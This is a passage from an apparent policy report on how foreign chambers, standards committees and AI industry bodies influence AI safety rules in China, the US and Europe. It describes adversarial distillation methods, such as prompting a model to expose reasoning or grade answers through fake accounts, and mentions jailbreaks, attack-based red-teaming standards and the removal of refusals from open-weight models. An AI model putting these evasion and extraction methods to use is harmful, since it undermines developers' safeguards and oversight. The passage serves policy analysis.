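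At the group's first meeting Zhou called for anticipating the risks of frontier AI and exploring how countries could recognise one another's evaluation results. Mutual recognition is the most promising idea for industry, because it would save companies the money they would spend repeating tests for dangerous capabilities in a second country. Chinese developers who sell abroad would gain as much as foreign ones. The two sides would first have to agree on what a good test is. They would also have to trust the laboratories that run it, which will be difficult while both governments treat AI as a security matter.

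### ISO and IEC as a shared forum

Companies from both countries can also meet in a committee that neither government controls. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created a joint AI committee, SC 42, in October 2017. Its members are countries, whose national standards bodies send experts, many of them from companies. The American standards body won a contested election to run the secretariat, and the committee's first chair, Wael Diab, was a senior director at Huawei. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018.

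More than 100 Chinese experts now work in SC 42. They have led six published documents, including a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, and were leading five more in late 2025, including guidance on the risks of generative AI. Some Western governments worry that China is taking over standards bodies like SC 42. The United States Studies Centre found that China's rise in ISO and IEC mostly reflected its growing economy and innovation, and that European countries still held more positions than their innovation would predict. It saw no sign of capture so far but thought it could emerge.

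The international work does influence Chinese standards. A national standard on managing AI risks, published in October 2025, draws on ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on the subject, for its description of the risk management process. But the Chinese drafters developed their own model for grading risks and assessing companies, so they didn't count the standard as an adoption of ISO/IEC 23894.

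The planned national standard on generative AI risks is following the same pattern. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international document and based their draft on its framework. At a December 2025 meeting, one of them said that the international document's technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China and would need substantial changes. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard first, to give China an early advantage in shaping how its generative AI industry develops.

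In both cases the general approach spread between the countries more easily than the specific requirements. For AI safety, this suggests that SC 42 could help companies in both countries use the same vocabulary for risks and the same steps for managing them. Regulators can't compare test results without these. But they fall far short of a shared test for whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them.

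The foreign experts also meet TC260 directly. In September 2025, more than 30 of them, from countries including Germany, the United States, Britain and France, joined over 900 Chinese participants at its meeting in Kunming, where the chairs of two international committees gave speeches (SESEC). Those committees deal with cybersecurity and consumer privacy, so the contacts are useful but only partly about AI.

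### Is it better to stay out?

Critics of participation can point to the committees' purpose. In 2016 TC260 was responsible for defining which technologies were "secure and controllable", a phrase that Segal said generally referred to Chinese intellectual property. Foreign members were helping to write a definition that could exclude their own products, and Chinese officials could cite their presence as proof of an open process. The AI committees have similar aims. At the December 2025 meeting, a CESI official described a transition to a "closed-loop" system in which China develops its own chips, models and evaluation methods. Foreign companies that improve those methods may be helping to build a market meant to function without them. They may also lend their names to standards that require political censorship.

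Supporters answer that the standards will be written whether or not foreign companies take part. Wilson said that committees often write "China-unique" standards around specifications that Chinese companies already use, which gives those companies a head start. A foreign company on the committee can at least object and begin changing its products before the standard is final, while one outside learns about the requirements when everyone else does. SESEC also advises European companies to stay involved.

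The WAPI case counts somewhat against supporters of joining the committees. Foreign companies did not help write that standard, which made it easier to attack as discriminatory, and they got it postponed by appealing to Washington and threatening to withhold chips. Both would have been more awkward if Intel had helped draft it. But few companies have a product that China needs as badly as it needed Intel's chips in 2004. Most would lose early access to drafts by staying out, without gaining any power to stop them.

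The objection that foreign companies lend legitimacy to Chinese standards by joining the committees is also weaker for national standards, because China doesn't need foreign consent to apply a standard at home. It matters more in ISO and IEC, where Chinese proposals need other countries' votes.

Participation seems worth it for drafts on topics such as agent shutdown, logging and incident response, where a better standard protects users regardless of who made the product. The case is much weaker for standards that decide whose products count as secure or which opinions a chatbot may express. Working Group 9 handles drafts that combine both kinds of rules. For example, the mandatory standard on AI companions covers data security, child protection and content safety, so a foreign member that wants to strengthen the protections for children would also be working on rules about what the companion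 may say.

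## What the associations ask for, and whom it serves

A seat on a Chinese standards committee helps AI safety only if the company holding it wants a safety practice adopted. Associations have sometimes used their influence to stop protective rules instead. In a well-studied case from Guangdong, the manufacturing province next to Hong Kong, foreign chambers opposed two laws that would have given workers more say.

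### Two labour laws in Guangdong

In 2010 a strike by Honda workers set off labour protests across China. To calm the workers, the governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen, one of its biggest cities, revived two draft laws they had suspended earlier, according to *The politics of labour legislation in southern China* (Hui and Chan, 2014). Shenzhen's draft covered collective consultation, the official Chinese term for bargaining between workers and employers over pay and conditions. Guangdong's covered the "democratic management" of companies, broadly a formal role for employees in company decisions. Foreign chambers of commerce strongly opposed the drafts, and the governments suspended discussion again.

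In a second article on the same two laws, *The Influence of Overseas Business Associations on Law-making in China* (2016), Hui and Chan argue that foreign capital drew power both from acting together through associations and from economic leverage. Foreign manufacturers had that leverage in Guangdong because the province depended on their factories. An export factory can move to another province or country more easily than a Chinese bank could replace its IBM servers in 2015, so officials had some reason to take complaints about costs seriously.

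The chambers probably helped bring about the second suspension. But the governments had already suspended the same drafts once, and they reopened them only because of the strikes. As the protests eased, officials who cared mainly about growth would have had less reason to continue, whatever the chambers wrote.

The chambers disagreed about the two laws. To explain why, Hui and Chan propose "varieties of transnational capital", adapting an idea from the political economists Peter Hall and David Soskice, who distinguished "varieties of capitalism" by how companies in different countries deal with workers, investors and one another. Hui and Chan find that two things determined a chamber's position.

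The first was its members' place in global production chains. A contract manufacturer that makes goods for foreign brands often has thin margins and customers who can switch to a cheaper supplier, so a wage increase hurts it directly. The brand owner can absorb the increase or pass it on.

The second was the model of industrial relations in the chamber's home country. Companies that bargain with unions at home already know roughly what it costs and how to manage it, so a law requiring it in China alarms them less than it alarms companies that have never done it.

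Both factors plausibly have equivalents in AI. A rule that made developers test their models would cost companies that only use AI little, but it would cost developers with small budgets a lot. Companies that already test models because another government requires it should object less to a Chinese rule requiring the same tests. However, the Guangdong study concerns how chambers reacted to rules that officials had proposed. The chambers' own lists of requests would show whether they propose protective rules themselves.

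### What the chambers request on AI

The British Chamber of Commerce in China's *British Business in China* (2026) makes seven recommendations in its chapter on data, cybersecurity and AI, and three more on AI and copyright in its chapter on intellectual property. The chamber drew its recommendations from a survey, roundtables in seven cities, and interviews with companies between December 2025 and May 2026, so they should be a fair guide to what its members care about.

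The table sorts these ten requests by what would change if the Chinese government did exactly what the chamber asked. Some requests have two parts, such as a call for rules that are "clear and operationally workable". These are sorted by the part that would require more of the government. In this example that part is workable rules, since a regulator can make a rule clear without making it lighter.

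| Category | What would change | British Chamber's requests | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Foreign companies could take part where they now can't | Workable conditions for foreign-invested companies in AI | 1 |
| Lower compliance cost | Companies would have to do less, or could do it more cheaply | Governance frameworks that stay workable | 1 |
| Legal clarity | Duties would stay the same, but companies would understand them better | Guidance on secure and compliant use of AI; clearer rules on data flows; consistent filing procedures; regular contact with regulators; clearer law on AI and copyright; dialogue with courts on AI disputes | 6 |
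| AI safety practice | Someone would have to do something new to reduce harm from AI | None | 0 |
| Protection of members' property | AI companies would have to respect other companies' content and data | Stronger copyright protection; action against unauthorised copying of data | 2 |

A generous reader could move the guidance on "secure and compliant use" into the safety row. It would be useful in helping companies follow China's existing rules, but it would not require model testing or incident reporting from anyone who doesn't already have to do it.

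The American chamber's requests look similar. None of the 14 recommendations in AmCham China's *2026 Policy Priorities* (2026) mentions AI. In the closest one, the chamber asks for data and cybersecurity rules that are "clear and proportionate". The chamber does address AI in its longer White Paper, where it calls on officials to consult foreign businesses more widely on AI and other emerging fields, according to Caixin Global's *US Firms in China Face Rising Compliance Burdens, AmCham China Says* (2026). Members could use that consultation to argue for a better test or for no test. An earlier edition suggested more sandbox trials, in which a regulator lets companies try something out under supervision before it settles the rules (AmCham China). Sandboxes can produce evidence about safety, but the chamber wanted them so that companies could run their digital operations.

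The same White Paper expresses concern about uncertainty in China's national security regulation, as Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. This could be a problem for AI safety, because Chinese regulators would probably issue a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities as an *anquan* rule, using the word that also covers national security and censorship. AmCham's members might then see the requirement as another example of the uncertainty they complain about, even if they would have accepted the same test in California.

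The European Chamber asks for far more than the others. Its latest Position Paper, released in September 2026, has 33 papers and 1,096 recommendations (Yin and Chen (2026), *China's increasingly position in global value chains makes it 'indispensable'*). One of the five headline requests in the previous year's edition was for an "open and inclusive digital transition" (European Chamber (2025)), which is mostly about access. The chamber also has a cybersecurity group that focuses on lobbying on security-related laws and their extension into banking, insurance and other industries, according to European Chamber's *Cybersecurity (Sub-working Group)*. An employee of the chipmaker Infineon chairs it, and the vice-chairs come from Reed Smith and KPMG. The ten British and 14 American requests are a small sample compared with the 1,096 European ones, or the more than 100 in AmCham's full White Paper,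 and a request for a safety practice could easily be in a chapter on medical devices or cars.

Still, one reason to expect few such requests about frontier AI is that the chambers' members in China mostly use AI and don't develop it. The British Chamber describes manufacturers using AI to reduce downtime and law firms using it to review documents. The chamber also says that none of the roughly 346 generative AI services that had completed official filings came from a foreign-invested company. It dates that figure to February 2026 but cites a government notice from April 2025, so the count may be out of date. If it's even roughly right, few members have a model in China that a testing rule would apply to, and the members who know most about such tests do their testing elsewhere.

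Users of AI can still want safer AI. The British Chamber's chapter mentions healthcare companies that want to know how AI can support medical decisions without weakening professional oversight, and it says that more transparency about AI systems would strengthen accountability. Neither point became a separate recommendation. A member that wants to know what a rule allows will be satisfied by the regulator's answer and has no particular need for new requirements.

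Unlike the others, the two requests about property would put new burdens on AI developers. British publishers and research companies want training data to be legal, traceable and transparent because they suspect AI companies of copying their work. Their motive is entirely commercial, but a record of what went into a model has other uses. TC260's framework, for example, proposes keeping sensitive material about weapons out of training data, and nobody can check that without such a record. The request for traceable data is the best example in the chambers' AI requests of a business group asking for a stricter rule, which it did because the rule would protect its members.

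The European Chamber also helps members understand their duties, as it did with the 2024 data rules. The March/April 2026 issue of its magazine, EURObiz (2026), included an article for foreign companies on reporting cybersecurity incidents.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

Seeing whether a request in a position paper had any effect requires comparing drafts of the rule. The generative AI measures are the obvious rule to trace because they are China's main rule for chatbots. The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, and the final text took effect on 15 August.

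The accuracy duty and the exemption for models that don't serve the public in mainland China were two of the changes. There were several others:

| Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every service offered to the public needs a security assessment | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need one | Fewer checks |
| Providers must stop a model from repeating prohibited output within three months, by retraining or similar means | No deadline, but providers must correct the model and report illegal content to the authorities | Mixed |
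| Providers must guard against users becoming over-reliant or addicted | The duty covers only minors | Less protection for adults |
| Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fines | Weaker deterrent |
| No provision on foreign services or foreign investment | The CAC can have non-compliant foreign services blocked, and foreign investors must follow investment law | New limits on foreign companies |

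Most of these changes loosen the rules, and a foreign chamber would have welcomed many of them. But foreign associations' requests during the comment period are poorly documented, so most of the evidence is the text itself. It contains nothing like the 2024 data rules' exemption for staff records, which mattered mainly to foreign companies. Chinese developers had as much to gain as foreign ones from every relaxation in the table, and probably more, because they were the ones about to launch chatbots in China. The only provisions in the table that single out foreigners made things harder for them, and no foreign chamber would have asked for those.

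The evidence for domestic causes is much stronger, and it includes more than pressure from Chinese companies and scholars who wanted a lighter rule. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo, the party's top policy-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI and its risks, and for an environment that encouraged innovation. The CAC had published the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final text. Three of them, the planning commission, the science ministry and MIIT, are responsible for helping Chinese technology grow. The final text's new articles on supporting chips, computing power and shared training data look much more like the work of these agencies than that of a foreign lobby.

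Foreign associations may have had a small influence. An official who wanted a lighter rule could have cited a foreign submission as further evidence that the accuracy duty was impossible to meet. But Chinese developers also knew this and could tell officials directly. The foreign chambers therefore deserve little or no credit in this case, even though they got much of what they presumably wanted.

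The effect on safety was mixed, and it came mostly from provisions that got little attention. The duty to correct a model that keeps producing prohibited output is unusual because it requires the provider to address the model itself, not just filter its output. The April version set a deadline, which developers disliked because retraining is slow and doesn't reliably remove a behaviour. The July version dropped the deadline and added a requirement to report to the authorities. This may be a better rule for AI safety, since the reports can show a regulator which failures recur, although the duty covers illegal content and not dangerous capabilities. Narrowing the duty on over-reliance was more clearly a loss for safety, and the CAC returned to a related concern with its 2026 rule on AI companions.

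### A Chinese chamber in Brussels

Chinese companies lobby foreign regulators too, with arguments much like those Western companies make in Beijing. In January 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to phase out equipment made by "high-risk suppliers" in critical infrastructure. The proposal doesn't name China, but the term is widely assumed to cover companies such as Huawei.

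On 6 May the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU (CCCEU), which represents Chinese companies in Europe, published *A Huge Cost of “Guardrails”*, a study with KPMG. The study estimated that forcing out Chinese suppliers in 18 critical sectors would cost the EU €367.8 billion between 2026 and 2030. The total includes €146.2 billion in direct losses from replacing and dismantling hardware and writing down assets, over €103 billion in wider losses such as lower efficiency and delayed digitalisation, and up to €80.9 billion for rebuilding systems and wasted resources, according to Yicai's *EU Plan to Replace Chinese Technology May Cost USD433 Billion, Report Says*.

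The estimate is best read as an upper bound. It assumes that the revision leads to the mandatory replacement of Chinese suppliers in all 18 sectors, but the real cost would depend on which suppliers and equipment the EU designates and how long operators get to replace them. Some of the equipment would wear out by 2030 anyway. The study was also supported by the CCCEU's digital working group and its member companies, which would lose the sales. Legislators would also need an estimate of the cost of the attacks or disruptions that the rule might prevent.

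The Commission didn't respond with its own estimate. When a Xinhua journalist asked about the study at a briefing, it replied that "not everything is about money", according to Vulcan Consulting's *It's not all about money when it comes to cybersecurity*. The consultancy adds that the Commission's impact assessment gave no precise figure for the burden on businesses and citizens. That is a weak position for a regulator, because the only number in circulation comes from the affected companies.

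The CCCEU's campaign ran alongside the Chinese government's. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had filed its own objections on 17 April. Beijing wanted the EU to drop the clauses defining "high risk" and "countries posing cybersecurity concerns", and threatened countermeasures about a week before the study came out (The Standard, *EU plan to phase out Chinese tech*). The China Chamber of International Commerce also submitted comments (Xinhua, *China's int'l trade promotion body voices opposition to EU's cybersecurity act revision*, 2026). At the end of July, China's trade promotion council was still calling on the EU to remove or substantially revise the country-specific provisions (Liu, *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, 2026). If the EU softens the text, the CCCEU's influence will be as hard to separate from Beijing's as the American associations'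 influence was from Washington's in 2011.

The CCCEU mainly asks for technology-neutral rules instead of origin-based restrictions, according to MLex's *Excluding Chinese suppliers under Cybersecurity Act risks costs to EU, says report* (2026). Western associations asked China for much the same in 2015 and 2016, and American companies are now asking the EU for it. In its *Cybersecurity Act review*, AmCham EU opposes origin-based restrictions in another European proposal, on cloud computing and AI, and asks for criteria based on objective risks.

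The security argument for this position is good. A rule that judges products by their flaws applies to every supplier, so it can improve European as well as Chinese equipment, whereas a ban on one country's products does nothing about flaws in the rest. But the argument leaves out what MOFCOM calls "non-technical risk", a category the Chinese side objects to, which includes the risk that a government will order a supplier to misuse its access. A laboratory can test a router today, but it can't test a software update that the manufacturer's government might order next year. Chinese regulators had a similar worry about American suppliers when they wrote the bank technology rules in 2014. Each country's companies tend to take this risk seriously in foreign suppliers but dismiss it in themselves.

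European Chamber officials said in June that Chinese companies in Europe increasingly face the barriers that European companies have long faced in China, and that this could make dialogue easier, according to Yicai's *EU Chamber Says Growing China-Europe Business Symmetry Offers Stronger Basis for Dialogue* (2026). That seems right for market access, where each side has a concession to offer the other. But a deal over barriers would loosen rules on both sides, and it would include a safety practice only if one side had a reason to propose it.

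### When business wants a common rule

Companies do sometimes have a commercial reason to want a common security rule. A company that sells in many countries pays separately to meet each country's requirements, and may prefer one strict rule to several different ones. BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026) takes this position on the same EU proposal. The association, which speaks for European business federations, prefers a single EU approach to trusted suppliers over 27 national regimes, provided that the common regime doesn't reduce legal and investment certainty. It also wants tighter limits on how the Commission uses its powers.

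Mutual recognition of tests for dangerous capabilities would offer AI developers the same kind of saving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sells its model in three markets and each requires its own $4 million test, for a total of $12 million. If the three governments agreed to accept one thorough test costing $7 million, the developer would save $5 million and the public in all three markets would get a better test. The developer and its association would have good reason to lobby for it.

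However, the developer would save even more with a common test that cost $3 million and found less, and most of all with no test. The cost of duplication gives companies a reason to want matching rules, but not strict ones. One way to keep the rules strict might be for the government of a large market to refuse to recognise weaker tests, so that the common test has to satisfy the strictest regulator. If either Washington or Beijing did this for AI, companies would probably rather meet its requirements everywhere than run a second set of tests.

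Pressure could also come from companies that already run the strict test and would gain if their competitors had to pay for it too. But these companies may write a test that suits their own laboratories and that smaller developers can't afford. Outsiders would struggle to tell a demanding test from an exclusionary one, and a Chinese regulator would have good reason to distrust it if all the companies recommending it were American.

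The third source of pressure is the companies that weak rules would harm. British publishers asked China for stricter rules on training data because they own the books. Banks, hospitals and insurers could similarly ask for incident reports or stricter rules on AI agents, because they would have to deal with the consequences of a failure. Chinese banks did something like this in 2015, when they resisted equipment they didn't trust. Both countries have customers like these, and chambers already represent many of them. They are better placed than developers to ask for a high standard, since somebody else would pay for most of the testing.

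All of this depends on governments already requiring something. The European associations have 27 national regimes to complain about. China does not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, so a developer that sells there has no duplicate test to eliminate. Its cheapest option for now is not to raise the issue, which is consistent with the associations' lists of requests.

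## AI industry bodies with and without Chinese members

Few members of the foreign chambers build frontier models, so the chambers can do little more than ask a government to require safety practices of other companies. AI companies have also set up their own bodies, some with both American and Chinese members. Such a body could get its members to adopt a practice without waiting for a regulator, if the right companies belong and membership carries obligations.

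### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on severe risks from advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still its only members in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the executive director's testimony to a US House subcommittee. All six are American. European developers and Elon Musk's xAI don't belong either, so the absence of Chinese companies doesn't by itself show that the Forum keeps them out.

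The Forum does more work on frontier risk than any other body covered here. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports (Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*). Most are about testing models for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and securing AI systems. A May 2025 brief discusses when a model's biological abilities call for more assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund, paid for by its founding members and philanthropists. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, which outside researchers and regulators can use (Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025)). The Forum's own revenue was only $3 million in the 2025 financial year, so it relies heavily on its members' staff for expertise.

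The Frontier Model Forum's strictest conditions apply at entry. According to its *Membership*, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. None of the criteria mentions nationality. But a company could meet them all and still release a model that its own review had flagged, because the criteria require only that a review can stop a release.

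Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information under an agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal models, and dangerous capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has no role in mandatory incident reporting, according to its presentation at a US government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum also advised against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, and against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. This advice is sensible, since companies that fear a legal filing will share less, but it also benefits members that want to avoid filing.

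Three of the Forum's members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want a stronger body. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three were working on one to set standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would support testing by outsiders before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify independent auditors, according to 李's summary for Chinese readers, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. Its membership rules are undecided.

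The model for this authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker it expels can no longer serve the public. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without a similar law, an AI developer that dislikes the authority's tests could leave. The companies haven't said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

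### Where American and Chinese companies sit together

PyTorch is free software that researchers around the world use to build and train AI models. American and Chinese AI companies probably cooperate more closely in its governing body, the PyTorch Foundation, than in any other body in this field. The foundation is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Huawei joined in 2023, and Alibaba Cloud joined at the highest level, Platinum, in May 2026 (Mitchell, *Alibaba Cloud joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member*, 2026). In September the foundation presented Alibaba Cloud at a Shanghai conference with two other new members, the chip designer Cambricon (Platinum) and Ant Group (Gold). More than 250 organisations in China contribute to the foundation's projects (Linux Foundation, *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*, 2026).

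Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba joined the PyTorch Foundation for commercial reasons. Huawei and Cambricon sell AI chips, and few customers will buy a chip that runs PyTorch badly. Alibaba has also launched AI chips that use PyTorch, as the foundation noted when the company joined. Each Platinum member gets one seat on the governing board and one on the technical council.

Membership commits these companies mainly to paying fees and following the foundation's procedures. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* lets the board approve budgets and manage the brand but gives it no say in the technical management of the code. A member can withdraw on ten business days' notice. A board like this couldn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, even if all its members wanted to.

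Shared code can still spread some security practices. One of the foundation's projects is Safetensors, a file format for model weights. Some older formats could run hidden code on the computer that opened the file, and Safetensors prevents this. Ant Group's talks in Shanghai were about secure, isolated environments for running AI agents. Developers who adopt such tools get the protection without signing a pledge or agreeing about AI risk. This only works for practices that can be built into software, though, and a dangerous model stored in the Safetensors format can still harm the public.

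The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a technical standard called Content Credentials, a signed record of the origin and edits of an image, video or audio file. Its founders included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. In July 2026 TikTok, previously a general member, joined the steering committee (C2PA, 2026). TikTok is only loosely a Chinese member. The Beijing company ByteDance created it, but it doesn't operate in mainland China, where ByteDance runs a separate app, Douyin.

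ByteDance has a good reason to care about the Content Credentials standard, because China's rules on hidden labels apply to Douyin. A company that handles both schemes would save money if they were compatible. Products that claim to conform to Content Credentials have to follow the specification, so C2PA has more influence over its members' products than most AI bodies do. However, knowing where a video came from doesn't help much with the risks of weapons or loss of control.

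MLCommons, an engineering consortium with both Chinese and American members, is best known for benchmarks of how fast computers train and run AI models. When it started in December 2020, Alibaba sat on its board alongside Google, Intel, Nvidia and Facebook. Its founding members also included Baidu and the server maker Inspur. Hardware companies in both countries wanted speed tests that customers would trust.

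In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. It uses 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, one of which covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and grades each system on a five-point scale. Half of the prompts are secret, so developers can't train their models on them. MLCommons later worked on a Chinese-language version with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. A consortium that holds secret prompts could give American and Chinese models the same test without the developers having to show each other how their models work.

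AILuminate measures whether a chatbot gives unsafe answers, not what it knows. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but refuses would do well. This is a serious gap for models with published weights, because users can remove the refusals. Companies also don't have to take the test or publish the result. The companies that MLCommons named when it set up its safety group in 2023 were mostly American, and included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Chinese companies had joined MLCommons for its hardware benchmarks.

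### Why Baidu left the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss the ethics of AI with academics and civil society groups. Baidu joined in October 2018 as its first Chinese member, but didn't renew its membership in 2020. Reports at the time mentioned the cost of membership and tension between the United States and China.

Baidu left the partnership in 2020, three years before the partnership published its most relevant work, guidance on releasing large AI models safely. Baidu can't have left to avoid that guidance, which is voluntary and recommends stricter precautions for more capable models. A company that gets little from a membership may well drop it when money is short or politics makes it awkward, and Baidu had little commercial reason to stay. Alibaba and Huawei have kept working on PyTorch even as US-China relations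 have become much worse, because their products depend on it.

### Pledges and a security-testing standard

The Seoul commitments went further than anything the mixed associations have done. Britain and South Korea organised them for an AI summit in May 2024, and 16 companies signed at first. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, but two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The companies promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

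Nobody enforces the promise to publish frameworks. They were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, and Zhipu missed the deadline, as did some Western signatories, including the French company Mistral. Zhipu later staged the release of GLM-5.3, which is roughly what a company that took the promise seriously might do, but it could also have done this because American developers were doing it or because it worried about how regulators would react.

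China's AI Industry Alliance formed in 2017 with the backing of government ministries, and CAICT, a think tank supervised by MIIT, provides its secretariat. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments, including DeepSeek, which hadn't signed in Seoul, and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on frontier safety. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they didn't promise to set thresholds or to stop if a model crossed one.

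The Chinese pledge may still influence its signatories more. CAICT runs AI evaluations and advises regulators, so a Chinese company has reason to think that CAICT or the regulators will notice whether it keeps its word. A foreign association that wanted to strengthen the commitments would therefore need to persuade CAICT at least as much as the companies.

The World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva organisation with strong Chinese participation, published two security-testing standards at a UN event in April 2024. One is for applications built on generative AI. The other, which Ant Group led, describes how to test a language model by attacking it. It sorts attacks into four levels by how much the attacker knows about the model, from random attempts to full access to its inner workings, and measures how often they succeed. Specialists from American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI,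 Nvidia, Baidu and Tencent, helped write or review the standards.

That is shared technical work on AI security, and it is closer to red-teaming than anything the PyTorch Foundation does. But the standards cover whether someone can make a model misbehave, not how much damage the model could then do. They are also voluntary, and a specialist who reviews a document doesn't commit their employer to using it. An American lab is more likely to follow its own methods or the Forum's.

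Other safety programmes gather mainly one country's companies. The World Internet Conference (WIC), a Chinese-led organisation, has an AI safety programme whose leads include Alibaba, Tencent, CAICT and China Mobile. The few leads with foreign ties include Nokia Shanghai Bell and the Cloud Security Alliance (WIC's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025)). None of the WIC members on the list is an American frontier developer. In December 2026 AI developers signed ten principles for responsible development that a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, all of them American.

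### How the Forum took up distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) said that people largely accept researchers distilling another company's model as long as they aren't trying to build a commercial competitor to that company. The dispute is about companies that distill other companies' models to compete with them, usually in violation of the stronger model's terms of service.

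The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the main methods of distillation. A distiller may ask a stronger model to solve hard problems and write out its reasoning, then train a weaker model on the questions, reasoning and answers. Companies usually hide some of this reasoning, so the distiller may instead ask the model to correct its own attempt, or to grade answers and explain the criteria. Ordinary users make similar requests, which makes distillation hard to detect. A company that sees only its own traffic might miss a campaign that would be obvious if several companies shared what they had seen.

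After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that DeepSeek had copied from ChatGPT. OpenAI repeated the allegation to a congressional committee in February 2026. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a signatory of the Seoul commitments, of distilling Claude through large numbers of fake accounts. The Forum published its brief on distillation the same day, without naming any country or company.

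On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher action, described this as an announcement by the companies and said they would also report Chinese efforts publicly. Bloomberg's version is safer to rely on. The companies may not have needed a new agreement, since the March 2025 one already covered unauthorised access to models and information about who might be behind it.

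The companies and their supporters give three reasons for this. The Forum's stated reason is safety. A copied model can pick up dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards, and if the copier publishes the weights, anyone can use them. Meserole added a national security reason: foreign rivals could speed up their AI development, and state-linked hackers could then use the results against the United States. An essay in Just Security makes a similar case about the Chinese military. The commercial reason is that Chinese models are often cheaper or free, and a company that distils avoids much of the cost of developing the abilities itself.

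The safety reason is serious, but it doesn't depend on who does the copying. A careless American start-up would create the same danger, and a Chinese lab that added good safeguards to a copied model would remove much of it. The commercial and national security objections would remain, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly still object, which suggests that safety isn't their only reason and perhaps not the main one.

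### What this does to the chance of a shared forum

In February 2026, two months before Bloomberg's report, the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). In principle that could have included a Chinese lab, but this now seems much less likely.

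If Zhipu joined and signed the sharing agreement, it might see how American companies detect distillation, which would help anyone trying to avoid detection. The existing members would probably stop sharing their best information about both jailbreaks and distillation. Zhipu might have to explain to its own government why it had joined a group that American officials and journalists describe as a defence against Chinese companies. The other members would have to explain to Congress why they had admitted it.

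The Forum could avoid some of this by keeping distillation separate from the rest of its work. Meserole called the sharing arrangement, which all six members have signed, a "side agreement". A new member could perhaps take part in the work on biological risks without signing it. The Forum also publishes most of its guidance, so Chinese labs can already read its advice on thresholds and testing without joining. They can't read its private material, and the Forum has said that some of its tools are too sensitive to release publicly.

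A distillation dispute could in theory end with a common rule about when one company may train on another's outputs, but the two sides have little to trade. Many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow distillation, so they would gain less from the rule than companies that keep their models closed. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that distillation at scale takes a lot of computing power, which makes it another argument in Washington for export controls on chips. That is unlikely to make Chinese companies want to discuss it.

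### Competition law

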